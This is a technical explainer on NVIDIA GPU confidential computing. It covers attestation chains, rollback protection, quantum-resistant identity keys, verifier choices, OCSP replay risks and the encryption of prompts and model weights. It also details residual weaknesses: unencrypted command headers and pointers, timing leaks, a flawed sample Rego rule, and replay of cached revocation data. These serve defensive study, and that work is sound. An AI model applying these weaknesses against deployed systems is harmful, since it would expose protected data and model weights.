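Sources also disagree about which processor does the attesting. In a 2023 talk at an NVIDIA conference, cited by Gu and colleagues, the speakers said the FSP does it. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it, and Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access the device identity key. According to the forum thread, an isolated part of the GSP's firmware signs the messages. In another thread, *About CE and SEC2*, a reply on NVIDIA's behalf says that SEC2 is an internal name and that the company does not document it further.

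The accounts may describe different steps, such as one processor certifying the attestation key and another signing reports with it. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the work from one processor to another as the design evolved. They argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, because the user has to trust both. That is reasonable for a user, who receives the same signature either way. But a researcher looking for flaws would want to know which processor can use the identity key, because a bug in that processor could let an attacker sign anything as that GPU.

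### Firmware hashes inside certificates

NVIDIA documents the corresponding chain for its ConnectX-8 network card more clearly. The chain has six certificates, which NVIDIA numbers from L1 at the top to L6 at the bottom:

| Certificate | Where it comes from | Firmware information |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Part of the card's firmware image | None listed |
| L4 | Installed at the factory in write-protected memory | None listed |
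| L5 | Created by the card at each boot | Hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable code |
| L6 | Created by the card at each boot | Hash of the runtime firmware |

L6's private key signs the card's measurements. A user who checks the certificates therefore receives signed hashes of the main firmware before asking for any measurements. L5 and L6 exist only in volatile memory, so they disappear when the power goes off, and the card makes new ones at the next start.

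The newer ConnectX-9 has the same six levels, but NVIDIA stores the hashes under a different identifier in the certificate. On the ConnectX-8, NVIDIA followed a draft standard and used an identifier that the official registry reserves for another kind of record. Software that checks both cards has to look for the hashes under both identifiers.

### Preventing a return to old firmware

In a rollback attack, a malicious host reinstalls old firmware to exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since repaired. The host can do this because the old version still has a valid signature.

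To prevent rollback to older firmware, the manufacturer gives each release a security version number, and the chip stores the minimum accepted number in fuses. Each increase blows more fuses, so the minimum can rise but never fall. Caliptra's boot ROM refuses any firmware whose number is below the minimum, even if the signature is valid. Caliptra has only 128 fuses for this number, so CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to use them sparingly.

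Blowing the fuse also stops the owner from going back to the old firmware if the new version turns out to be unreliable. A data centre may therefore want to run the new version for a while first, and during that time the old one will still start. In the meantime, a remote user can reject a chip running old firmware, because the certificate for Caliptra's first firmware key shows both the firmware's number and the fused minimum. The server's vendor can also use a separate fuse to turn off Caliptra's rollback check, for example because another part of the server performs that check, and Caliptra includes this setting in its measurements.

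NVIDIA has published less about its GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks the GPUs should withstand, but do not describe a version counter.

If a chip encrypted its stored data with a key that depended on the exact firmware, it could not read that data after an update. Google solves this with a second secret that is derived without the code hash and stays the same after an update, but a flawed old version of the firmware can derive it too.

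Caliptra instead ties storage keys to the firmware's security version number. The boot ROM starts from a secret and applies a one-way function repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. If the highest possible number were 5, version 4 would get its key after one application and version 3 after two. Version 4 could still read old data by applying the function once more to get version 3's key. An attacker who reinstalled version 3 couldn't reverse the function to get version 4's key, and so couldn't read anything encrypted since the update.

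### Identity keys and quantum computers

Caliptra's original identity key uses P-384, a standard elliptic curve, and the H100's identity key is also a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to compute the private key from the public one. Anyone who requests the chip's certificate gets its public key, so an attacker with such a computer could compute the private key and sign as that chip without physical access to it.

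Unlike a website, which can switch to quantum-resistant keys and certificates, an accelerator can't replace its fused identity key or its boot ROM. In principle, new firmware might derive a quantum-resistant key from a secret the chip already has. But the chip would have to vouch for the new key by signing it with the old one, and that signature proves nothing once attackers can forge it, so the owner would have to make the switch before then.

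Caliptra 2.x gives the chip both an elliptic-curve key and a quantum-resistant ML-DSA key from the start. The boot ROM puts the same identity secret through the KDF twice, with different labels:

P-384 seed = KDF(identity secret, "idevid_ecc_key")

ML-DSA seed = KDF(identity secret, "idevid_mldsa_key")

The ROM generates one key pair from each seed, then repeats the procedure for the local identity and the first firmware key. The CHIPS Alliance ROM specification keeps the two certificate chains separate, so P-384 keys sign the P-384 certificates and ML-DSA keys sign the ML-DSA certificates.

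Both chains start from one secret, but breaking the P-384 chain does not break the ML-DSA chain. An attacker who computes the P-384 private key would still have to reverse the KDF to get the shared secret, and quantum computers help much less with that. However, the user's software has to require the ML-DSA chain, because this attacker can forge the P-384 chain.

Secure boot has the same weakness, since a quantum computer could forge the manufacturer's elliptic-curve or RSA signature on malicious firmware. Even Caliptra's first version could therefore require a second firmware signature, made with a scheme called LMS that relies only on hash functions. Each LMS key can make a limited number of signatures, 32,768 in Caliptra's case, but the manufacturer can have 32 keys, enough for about a million signatures. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA as an alternative to LMS. The ROM also checks the elliptic-curve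 signature, so an attacker has to forge both.

The CHIPS Alliance roadmap dates version 2.0 to April 2025. By then many H100s were already in use, and the only identity key NVIDIA describes for them is the elliptic-curve one.

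## How does a remote party check a GPU, step by step?

Suppose a company rents an H100 and attaches it to a confidential VM. A server on the company's premises holds the key to an encrypted model and releases the key only after the GPU passes attestation. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how this check works by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software on a working H100.

### How the driver gets the evidence

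The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. In SPDM, a requester requests a device's certificates or measurements, and a responder on the device supplies them. On the H100, the requester is part of the driver, which runs inside the confidential VM. The responder runs on the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU's resources. During start-up, the driver and the GPU also establish a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt their later traffic.

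The request for measurements contains the nonce. The GPU signs the request together with its response, and the attestation report contains both messages. A verifier on another machine can therefore check the signature without having watched the exchange.

### From nonce to result

1. The company's server generates a nonce of 32 random bytes and sends it to the verifier, which in this example is a program in the confidential VM. NVIDIA's software rejects a nonce of any other length, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The nonce stops the host from replaying a report that it recorded earlier.

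2. The verifier fetches five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The driver supplies the other three: the Provisioner certificate, the model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate. This step only collects evidence, so it doesn't stop any attack yet.

3. The verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy. A root certificate is signed with its own key, so anyone can make one. An attacker who had tampered with the driver could otherwise supply a false root with a whole false chain below it, and every signature would be correct. The trusted copy comes with the verifier software, so the company must get that software from a source it trusts.

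4. The verifier checks the signature on each certificate with the public key in the certificate above it. This exposes an emulated GPU, because NVIDIA hasn't certified its key.

5. The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). This stops a thief who has extracted a real GPU's key, provided that NVIDIA knows about the theft. The thief's certificates and signatures would pass every other check. In NVIDIA's sample results, the GPU's certificate chain expires at the end of the year 9999, so NVIDIA can't simply wait for a stolen identity to expire.

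6. The verifier requests the attestation report from the GPU and checks its signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. If the host has changed a hash or a version number along the way, the signature no longer fits.

7. The verifier compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent. It also compares the firmware identifier (FWID) in the report with the one in the attestation certificate. Altered firmware could put a false identifier in its report, but it can't change the certificate unless it can also use the device identity key.

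8. The verifier reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware in the flash memory on the GPU's circuit board. It uses them to fetch two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), the signed files in which NVIDIA lists the expected measurements. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root and checks for revocation. This stops the host from writing reference values that match its own altered firmware.

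9. The verifier compares the report's measurements with the values in the manifests. This catches altered firmware and incorrect settings on a GPU that is otherwise genuine.

10. The verifier issues a result. If the GPU has passed, the user can switch it to its READY state, in which it accepts programs. This prevents software in the VM from sending data to the GPU before the check is complete.

### Comparing the measurements

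NVIDIA releases the VBIOS and the driver separately, so each manifest covers only some of the report's 64 slots. This example has five slots and invented two-character hashes.

| Slot | Report | VBIOS manifest | Driver manifest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1 | a1 | – | Match |
| 1 | 7c | – | 7c | Match |
| 2 | 5e | 09 or 5e | – | Match |
| 3 | d2 | – | 40 | Mismatch |
| 4 | 66 | – | – | Not compared |

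The VBIOS manifest allows either of two values for slot 2. The mismatch in slot 3 makes the whole comparison fail. If both manifests had an active value for the same slot, NVIDIA's verifier would report a conflict instead of choosing between them.

Anyone can look up the manifests. According to an IETF wiki page, NVIDIA's service publishes a list of identifiers, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, and returns the manifest for any of them.

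Outdated firmware can still produce a match, because the verifier chooses the manifests by the version numbers in the report. It compares a two-year-old VBIOS with the manifest from two years ago. A rollback to flawed firmware can go unnoticed unless the chip refuses to start the old version or NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate. The result includes both version numbers, so the company can also check them against its own list of accepted versions.

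### A result in which everything passes

A verifier's result consists of named statements called claims. The example below uses claim names and sample version numbers from version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | The nonce from step 1 |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true |
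| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Status "valid", OCSP status "good" |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | true |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-cert-chain` | Status "valid", OCSP status "good" |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-cert-chain` | Status "valid", OCSP status "good" |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | 550.90.07 |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | 96.00.9F.00.01 |
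| `measres` (measurement comparison) | success |
| `secboot` (secure boot) | true |
| `dbgstat` (debug facilities) | disabled |
| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | null |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true |

NVIDIA also runs a verifier as an online service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, explain that NRAS returns its claims in an Entity Attestation Token, which is signed text in a common web format, JSON Web Token. For a server with several GPUs, the result has one set of claims per GPU and an overall token containing a hash of each set. The relying party recomputes these hashes, so the host can't replace a failing GPU's claims with those of a healthy GPU elsewhere.

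The nonce-match claim shows only that the report contained the nonce given to the verifier, which may not be the nonce that the company's server generated. A token from last week also has this claim set to true. The server therefore has to compare `eat_nonce` with its own nonce and check the token's signature and expiry time. A sample token from Intel (2026), which runs a similar service, expires five minutes after it is issued.

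### What to do when a check fails

If the report contains the wrong nonce, the claim `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` is false, or NRAS may return the error `NONCE_NOT_MATCHING` with an empty set of claims. Either way, the company's server should withhold the model key and try again with a new nonce. NVIDIA advises users to repeat the attestation, with a different driver if necessary, and to report the problem if it persists. That advice suits a software fault, but the server can't distinguish one from a replay attack. If new nonces keep failing, the company should stop using the machine.

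When NVIDIA revokes a certificate, the status of the chain that contains it becomes "revoked". If it is the GPU's own chain, NVIDIA tells the user to stop using the device and replace it, and retrying with a new nonce won't help. If it is a manifest's chain, NVIDIA has withdrawn that release of the driver or VBIOS. The GPU may be sound, so the operator can install another release and repeat the check. Until then, the server should withhold the key.

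The warning claim, `x-nvidia-attestation-warning`, is set when a certificate is revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD". A hold is normally a suspension that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* explains that a hold on a manifest's certificate marks early-access software. NVIDIA's verifier rejects such software by default because it requires an OCSP status of "good", but a user can choose to allow holds. Allowing them is reasonable on a test machine with dummy data, but a server that protects a valuable model should keep the default and wait for a full release. NVIDIA's explanation covers only manifests, so a hold on the GPU's own certificate should count as a revocation.

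A genuine GPU with correct signatures may still be in debug mode, in which case `dbgstat` is "enabled". The H100 has a debug mode called devtools for studying how fast programs run. Normal confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer things about the data. If `dbgstat` is "enabled", the server should withhold the key until the operator has restarted the GPU in production mode and it has passed a new attestation. NVIDIA doesn't state whether debug mode alone makes the overall result false, so the server should check `dbgstat` separately.

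If a measurement doesn't match, `measres` is "fail" and the whole attestation fails. Altered firmware can cause a mismatch, but so can devtools mode, an unsupported driver or VBIOS version, or repaired memory. NVIDIA lists the driver in the example, 550.90.07, among several that fail on Hopper GPUs whose faulty memory channels have been disabled. Versions 550.127.05 and later accept these repaired GPUs.

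NVIDIA suggests that users show this advisory to their security teams to confirm that a failure is harmless. But altered firmware also causes a mismatch, so the advisory can't rule out tampering on a particular GPU. Installing the newer driver and attesting again is a better test. The general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to reset the device, reload the driver and repeat the check. If the GPU still fails, they should stop using it and tell the machine's owner.

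In a server with several GPUs, some may pass attestation while others fail. In Intel's example, GPU-0 passes but GPU-1 has a measurement mismatch, so the overall result is false. The relying party can check the individual claims and take only GPU-1 out of service.

### Writing rules for the relying party

NVIDIA's and Intel's tools let the relying party write its own acceptance rules in a language called Rego. Their sample rules default to refusal, so a missing claim leads to refusal.

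These rules are easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* includes a sample rule meant to check whether all measurements match, but the relevant line is just `result.measres`. In Rego, any defined value except false counts as true, including the string "fail", so the line would accept a GPU with a measurement mismatch. A safe rule requires `measres` to equal "success", as Intel's sample rule for secure boot does. Requiring "success" is also safer than rejecting "fail", because Intel's example of a failed comparison has the value "comparison-fail".

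Sample rules from both companies test every GPU in the result but don't count them. If a company rented eight GPUs and the result lists only seven, all seven may pass while the eighth goes unchecked. An empty list is worse, because Rego passes a test of every item when there are no items, so no GPU is checked at all. The renter should check the number of GPUs and compare each one's identifier, `ueid`, with its own records.

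NVIDIA has also changed the claims between versions. In version 2.0, a single true-or-false claim covered both the GPU's certificate chain and the firmware identifier. Version 3.0 splits it into separate claims and gives the certificate status in more detail. A claim that a rule checks in one version may therefore be missing in the other, which is safe only if the rule rejects the GPU by default.

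### Who should run the verifier?

The user runs NVIDIA's local verifier in the confidential VM, where it does all the checking. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists two cloud services that it still needs, one for manifests and one for revocation status. The local verifier suits software in the same VM that needs to decide whether to use the GPU.

The company's remote server has less reason to trust the local verifier's result, because an attacker who controls the VM can alter the verifier to always report success. The verifier is open source, so it can't contain a secret NVIDIA key for signing its results. Before trusting the result, the server would need evidence from the CPU that the VM started with the correct software.

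With NRAS, software in the VM collects the GPU's evidence and sends it to NVIDIA. NRAS fetches the manifests, checks for revocation, compares the measurements and signs the result. The server can check this signature, so an attacker in the VM can't change a failure into a pass. Some of NRAS's error codes refer to an enclave and a "Nitro" attestation document, which suggests that NRAS checks the evidence inside a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's isolated environment.

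NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks NRAS highest for security. That is fair if the alternative is a verifier in a VM that the relying party hasn't checked. But NRAS compares the same GPU evidence with the same manifests as the local verifier does, and the relying party has to trust NVIDIA to do the comparison honestly.

The company can avoid both problems by running the verifier on its own server. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* describes a tool that can collect evidence on one machine and check it on another, as long as the user supplies the matching nonce. An attacker in the VM then can't tamper with the verifier, and the company doesn't depend on NRAS. The company still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data, and must keep the verifier up to date itself.

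The Intel Trust Authority service can check an Intel CPU's evidence and the GPU's evidence in one request. It verifies the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It then checks the signature on the token NRAS returns and includes that token's contents in its own. The company gets a single token for both chips but depends on two services. If NRAS is down, Intel doesn't issue a token. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that client software retry.

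The combined token also needs careful reading. In Intel's sample, the GPUs pass every test but the CPU's security status is "OutOfDate", which a rule that checks only `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` would miss.

Intel can also check the GPU evidence with its own local verifier. Intel then doesn't need to call NRAS for each attestation, but it still gets manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

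| Verifier | Whom the company trusts to check the GPU | Online services needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local verifier in the VM | Whoever controls the software in the VM | NVIDIA's manifest and OCSP services |
| Verifier on the company's server | The company itself | NVIDIA's manifest and OCSP services |
| NRAS | NVIDIA | NRAS and the two services it uses |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel and NVIDIA | Intel's service, NRAS and the two services NRAS uses |
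| Intel Trust Authority with a local verifier | Intel | Intel's service and NVIDIA's manifest and certificate-status data |

A later section examines the dependence on NVIDIA that all five options share.

### Cached answers and machines without a network

A data centre that starts thousands of VMs a day may want to keep copies of manifests and revocation data instead of downloading them each time. Manifests are fairly safe to store because NVIDIA signs them, so nobody can alter a copy unnoticed. According to the IETF page, NVIDIA's service doesn't specify how long a copy stays current, so each user has to decide. The manifest certificates in Intel's sample expire in late 2027, so a stored manifest can stop passing the check while the driver it describes is still in use.

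Revocation data goes out of date quickly. An OCSP response is signed and valid for a limited time, which is 24 hours in the sample in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. Suppose a thief extracts a GPU's identity key and NVIDIA revokes the certificate at noon. The host recorded a "good" response at 11:55 that morning, valid for 24 hours. If the verifier puts a new nonce in each OCSP query, it rejects the recording. This nonce is separate from the one in the GPU's report and shows only that the revocation answer is new. If the verifier accepts responses without a nonce, the stolen identity can keep passing for almost 24 hours after the revocation. If it also ignores the expiry time, the recording works indefinitely.

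NVIDIA's default policy requires the OCSP nonce to match, but users who need speed can turn that check off and use cached responses. NVIDIA then recommends HTTPS, which it describes as only a partial defence against replays. HTTPS prevents the host from inserting a recorded response into the connection, but it doesn't help if the cache holds an old response. The company checking the GPU should therefore run the cache itself instead of leaving it to the cloud provider.

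NVIDIA's documentation also contains an OCSP command that is unsafe to copy into a real system because it turns off the nonce and the check of the response's signature. This may be convenient for testing, but a malicious host could then answer the query with a forged "good" status.

The host can also block the OCSP query. NVIDIA's verifier stops with an error if a network problem persists, and the relying party should treat that error as a failure. If the relying party released the key whenever the OCSP service was unreachable, the host could get around any revocation by cutting the connection.

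NVIDIA's advice for machines with no outside connection is inconsistent. *Integration Options* describes local verification as having "zero network dependencies after setup", yet the same table rates its network dependency as medium. The *Configuration Guide* shows that the verifier can read manifests from a local folder, but its OCSP settings still point to an online service. A stored OCSP response fails the default policy because it can't contain a nonce that the verifier has just generated.

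NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes another option, a product called Trust Outpost, which runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of manifests and OCSP data. The customer needs an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Trust Outpost's data won't include a new revocation until somebody updates it, so the operators of an isolated site have to decide how many days of delay they can accept.

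An operator could instead take a nonce from a connected machine to the isolated one, save the GPU's report to a file, and bring it back to the connected machine, which can get current revocation data when it checks the report. This takes longer, and the GPU may restart with different settings between the report and the result. It's more practical for an occasional inspection than for a server that has to release a key every few minutes.

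### What the measurements leave out

A GPU contains too much changing data for NVIDIA to hash all of it and predict the correct result, so NVIDIA measures only firmware, fuses and selected registers. Registers are small storage locations that hold settings, and the selected ones show whether the GPU has set up confidential mode correctly. A change in any other register would not affect the report.

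Some slots record security events, errors and user choices. Their values differ from machine to machine, so NVIDIA can't publish one correct value. Software in the VM can use these slots to confirm that a setting took effect, but a `measres` value of "success" doesn't cover them.

The name "driver measurements" is also misleading. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA driver. The reply explains that the driver delivers firmware to the GPU, which measures that firmware. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the part of the driver that runs on the CPU. An altered driver could therefore leak the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, even though the GPU's report is correct. To rule this out, the company needs evidence from the CPU about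 the software in the VM.

The measurements also don't cover the user's program or AI model, so two H100s with the same firmware and settings can report the same measurements while one runs a chatbot and the other trains a new model.

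## How does that check protect prompts and model weights?

A GPU that has passed attestation still receives prompts and model weights through a server that the host controls. The check would be of little use if the host could read the traffic or the GPU's memory, or alter the software in the confidential VM that sends the data. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their traffic and block outside access to most of their memory. The user needs a second attestation report, from the CPU, to verify the software in the VM.

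### Agreeing on keys while the host listens

When the driver in the VM first contacts the GPU, the two have no secret in common, and every message between them passes through the host. They solve this with a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as part of setting up the SPDM session. It works like this with small numbers:

1. Both sides use the public numbers 5 and 23.
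2. The driver picks the secret 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The GPU picks the secret 8 and sends 5⁸ mod 23 = 16.
3. The driver computes 16³ mod 23 = 2. The GPU computes 10⁸ mod 23 = 2.

The driver and the GPU now both have the number 2. The host saw 10 and 16, but it needs one of the two secrets to compute 2 from them, and with numbers of realistic size it can't find either secret. A host could also try to run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. SPDM has the device sign its side of the exchange to prevent this. A later section covers hosts that redirect connections.

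The two sides derive session keys from this shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on the H100: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in bulk. Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction of transfer, and for ordinary programs and the driver. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, also found 44 keys in use.

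NVIDIA's software in the VM then encrypts the prompt and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary server memory that both the GPU and the host can read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted prompt, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it inside the GPU. The answer takes the same path in reverse.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, gives each message a tag that only a holder of the key can compute. The tag also depends on a counter that each side tracks separately. If the host records message 17 and sends it again when the GPU's counter is at 18, the tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects the message.

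### When the GPU may start work

Sources disagree about whether the session keys come before or after attestation. NVIDIA's Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the key exchange first, then attestation, and say that CUDA programs, which do the AI computation, can run only after that. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues observed a working H100 as it started and found that the driver negotiated the shared secret before the GPU's main firmware was running, which supports Nertney and Mandakolathur's order, at least for the H100.

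The order matters because an encrypted connection doesn't show that the GPU is sound. The driver can set up working keys with a genuine GPU that has outdated firmware. The user's data is held back until software in the VM sets the GPU to READY, which it does after the check. CENSUS found that the READY state had to be set again after every reboot and that the attestation report doesn't include it. Altered software in the VM could skip the check and set the GPU to READY. The READY state therefore stops a correctly built VM from using the GPU before the check, but a remote company can't treat it as proof that anyone checked the GPU.

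### The protected memory region

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region, which the host can't read over PCIe. Once a compute core has used protected memory, the hardware blocks it from accessing any memory outside the region, so it can't leak the data. Only units that encrypt what they send, such as the copy engines, can move data out. The idea came from an older NVIDIA feature that keeps decrypted films in a closed area of graphics memory.

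The H100 doesn't encrypt data inside the region, although Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted too. NVIDIA relies instead on the memory's location. A server's main memory sits in sockets, where someone can insert a device that records the traffic. The GPU's memory chips share a sealed package with the processor, which leaves no place to insert such a device. The protection therefore depends on nobody opening the package, an attack the threat model excludes. Leaving the data unencrypted also lets the GPU use its memory at full speed.

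When the GPU resets, it deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access it again, so the next customer shouldn't find any of the previous customer's data.

The host can normally also read and change a GPU's registers, but in confidential mode a firewall in the GPU blocks its access to most of them. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time.

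| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 0.02% amounts to 1,042 fields. Some have to stay open so that the data centre can manage the GPU, but NVIDIA hasn't published what they all do. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain them. The test covered only reading, so it doesn't show which registers the host can still write to.

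### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues then examined the data in the shared buffers and found no unencrypted prompts or weights. But NVIDIA built confidential mode on top of older driver software, and some of the information that coordinates the work is still unprotected.

For example, when the driver sends commands to the GSP, it encrypts the content of each command but not its header or the pointers that mark the next command in the queue. The host can find the queue easily because a table in the shared memory lists the addresses of the queue's pages. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host only has to search for a page that begins with that page's own address. The host can see from the headers when commands arrive and sometimes guess what kind they are. It could also change the pointers, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

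Transfer times also leak a little information. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP during the life of one VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that times the transfers can tell large ones from small ones.

The orders to erase freed memory are signed, so the host can read but not forge them. The signal that reports that erasure is complete is unprotected, because SEC2, which does the erasing, can decrypt but not encrypt. A host could tamper with that signal, though Gu and colleagues don't demonstrate recovering data this way.

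These leaks seem minor compared with exposing the contents of a prompt. However, the researchers had the least visibility into the most important path, which carries prompts and weights through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They saw the software fetch session keys and call encryption functions, but they had to infer how it protects each kind of data, and they rate its security as unknown.

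### Why one report isn't enough

An altered driver could leak the session keys without changing the GPU's report, so evidence that the driver is unaltered has to come from the CPU's report. On Intel's processors, that report contains a measurement of the VM's firmware, four registers that the VM extends as it starts, and 64 bytes that the VM can set to any value.

Conversely, a CPU report can show that a VM runs exactly the approved software even if that software is attached to an emulated GPU, or to a real one with its protections off.

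| Situation | CPU report | GPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Approved VM, genuine GPU in confidential mode | Pass | Pass |
| Approved VM, emulated GPU | Pass | Fail |
| VM with an altered driver, genuine GPU | Fail | Pass |

The failure in the last row depends on how the operator builds the VM. The driver is a file on the VM's disk, which the CPU's measurements don't automatically cover. CENSUS recommends tools such as dm-verity, which checks the disk against a known hash. Without such a tool, a VM with an altered driver could pass both checks.

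The user also has to know that both reports come from the machine that will receive the data. CENSUS built a client and a server that link them through the 64 free bytes:

1. The client sends a nonce.
2. The VM creates a key pair and a certificate. It requests a CPU report and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash in the free bytes.
3. The client checks the report's signature, measurements, nonce and hash.
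4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate. The private key is inside the VM, so the connection must end there and not in the host.
5. Over this connection, the VM checks that the GPU is ready and not in a debug mode, runs the GPU attestation, and returns NVIDIA's signed result for the client to check.
6. The client uploads its work over the same connection.

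The VM chooses the nonce for the GPU in step 5, so the client relies on the VM to get a fresh answer. That is acceptable only because the client has already checked the VM's software.

CENSUS could reproduce the expected measurement of Google's VM firmware with a tool that Google provides, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the VM started with Google's firmware but can't find out everything the firmware does.

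### Releasing the key to a model

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a hospital, which runs it on a rented server. The developer doesn't want the hospital or the cloud provider to copy the weights. NVIDIA describes a procedure for this case:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The host can copy it but can't use it.
2. When the VM starts, a program inside it collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to a key broker, a server that controls the decryption key.
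3. The broker forwards the evidence to a verifier, which compares it with the developer's policy and the reference values. The verifier can pass the GPU's part to NVIDIA's attestation service.
4. If everything passes, the broker sends back a token, and the VM uses the token to request the key.
5. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU under the session keys.

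If the GPU is emulated, or if the driver is altered and the CPU report covers the disk, the hospital has only an encrypted file.

According to NVIDIA, attestation is typically a one-time step at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. But a VM that has passed keeps the key and the weights even if NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate a few hours later. The developer can refuse to release the key at the next start, or require the VM to attest again at intervals and write the software to stop if attestation fails.

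CENSUS compares the broker with an alternative in which the VM creates its own disk key and uses a virtual Trusted Platform Module to lock the key to the VM's measured state. The VM can then restart without a network connection, but nobody outside it can withdraw the key. A developer who wants to be able to end the hospital's access needs the broker, even though the model won't start when the broker is unreachable.

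The hospital's concern is different, because its patients' data will go into software that the developer wrote, and attestation shows only that this software is the approved version. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several things the scheme doesn't prevent, including a malicious program from the model's developer, a bug in the program that runs the model, and a program that logs the prompts. The hospital and the developer therefore have to agree in advance on the exact software, where it may send data and what it may log. NVIDIA suggests that they can often do this without full access to each other's source code, but that sensitive cases may call for a code review or an outside audit.

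Whoever runs the key broker can also undo the protection by approving the wrong measurements.

### Administrators who are already inside the VM

Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, software that distributes them across servers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can often open a command line inside a running confidential VM. The hardware keeps the host out of the VM, but it doesn't distinguish this administrator's commands from the VM's own programs.

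Their system therefore gives secrets only to the AI program, not to the whole VM. A key server first checks the VM and the GPU. A module in the VM's operating system then hashes the running AI program and signs the hash, and the key server releases the decryption key only if that hash is on its list too. The system also turns off the operating system's memory-dumping functions so that the administrator can't copy the program's memory. NVIDIA's own scheme likewise aims to keep out cluster administrators and their standard debugging tools. A model owner should check which of these layers a deployment has, because an administrator may still have command-line access inside a confidential VM.

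### Several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so they are split across several. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that doesn't pass through the CPU. The encryption described so far covers only PCIe, so it doesn't protect data sent over NVLink.

The H100's confidential mode at first supported one GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives a single VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The mode requires all eight GPUs, and traffic over NVLink is unencrypted.

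In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks whether a physical attacker could therefore read that traffic. The reply says yes and describes the mode as a deliberate trade of security for speed. It adds that recording equipment is probably hard to get because NVLink is proprietary, and that an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. That makes an attack expensive, but the weights of a leading model might be worth it to a well-funded thief. Administrators without physical access still can't read the traffic, because all the GPUs and switches are assigned to one VM.

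Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, in groups of up to eight. Customers got this feature later than the chips. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user couldn't get NVLink to appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs and was promised support in a coming release. A user later reported eight B200s working with full encryption on driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid ran the same setup in June 2026.

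VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale system announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### Direct access without the bounce buffer

The bounce buffer slows data transfers, and it forces NVIDIA's programmers to decide for each piece of data whether to encrypt it, which is how the plaintext headers came about. Two standards, PCIe IDE and TDISP, would remove the need for the buffer. PCIe IDE encrypts everything on the PCIe link in hardware, and TDISP sets the rules by which a confidential VM accepts a device into its trusted area. A GPU that the VM has accepted could read and write the VM's private memory directly.

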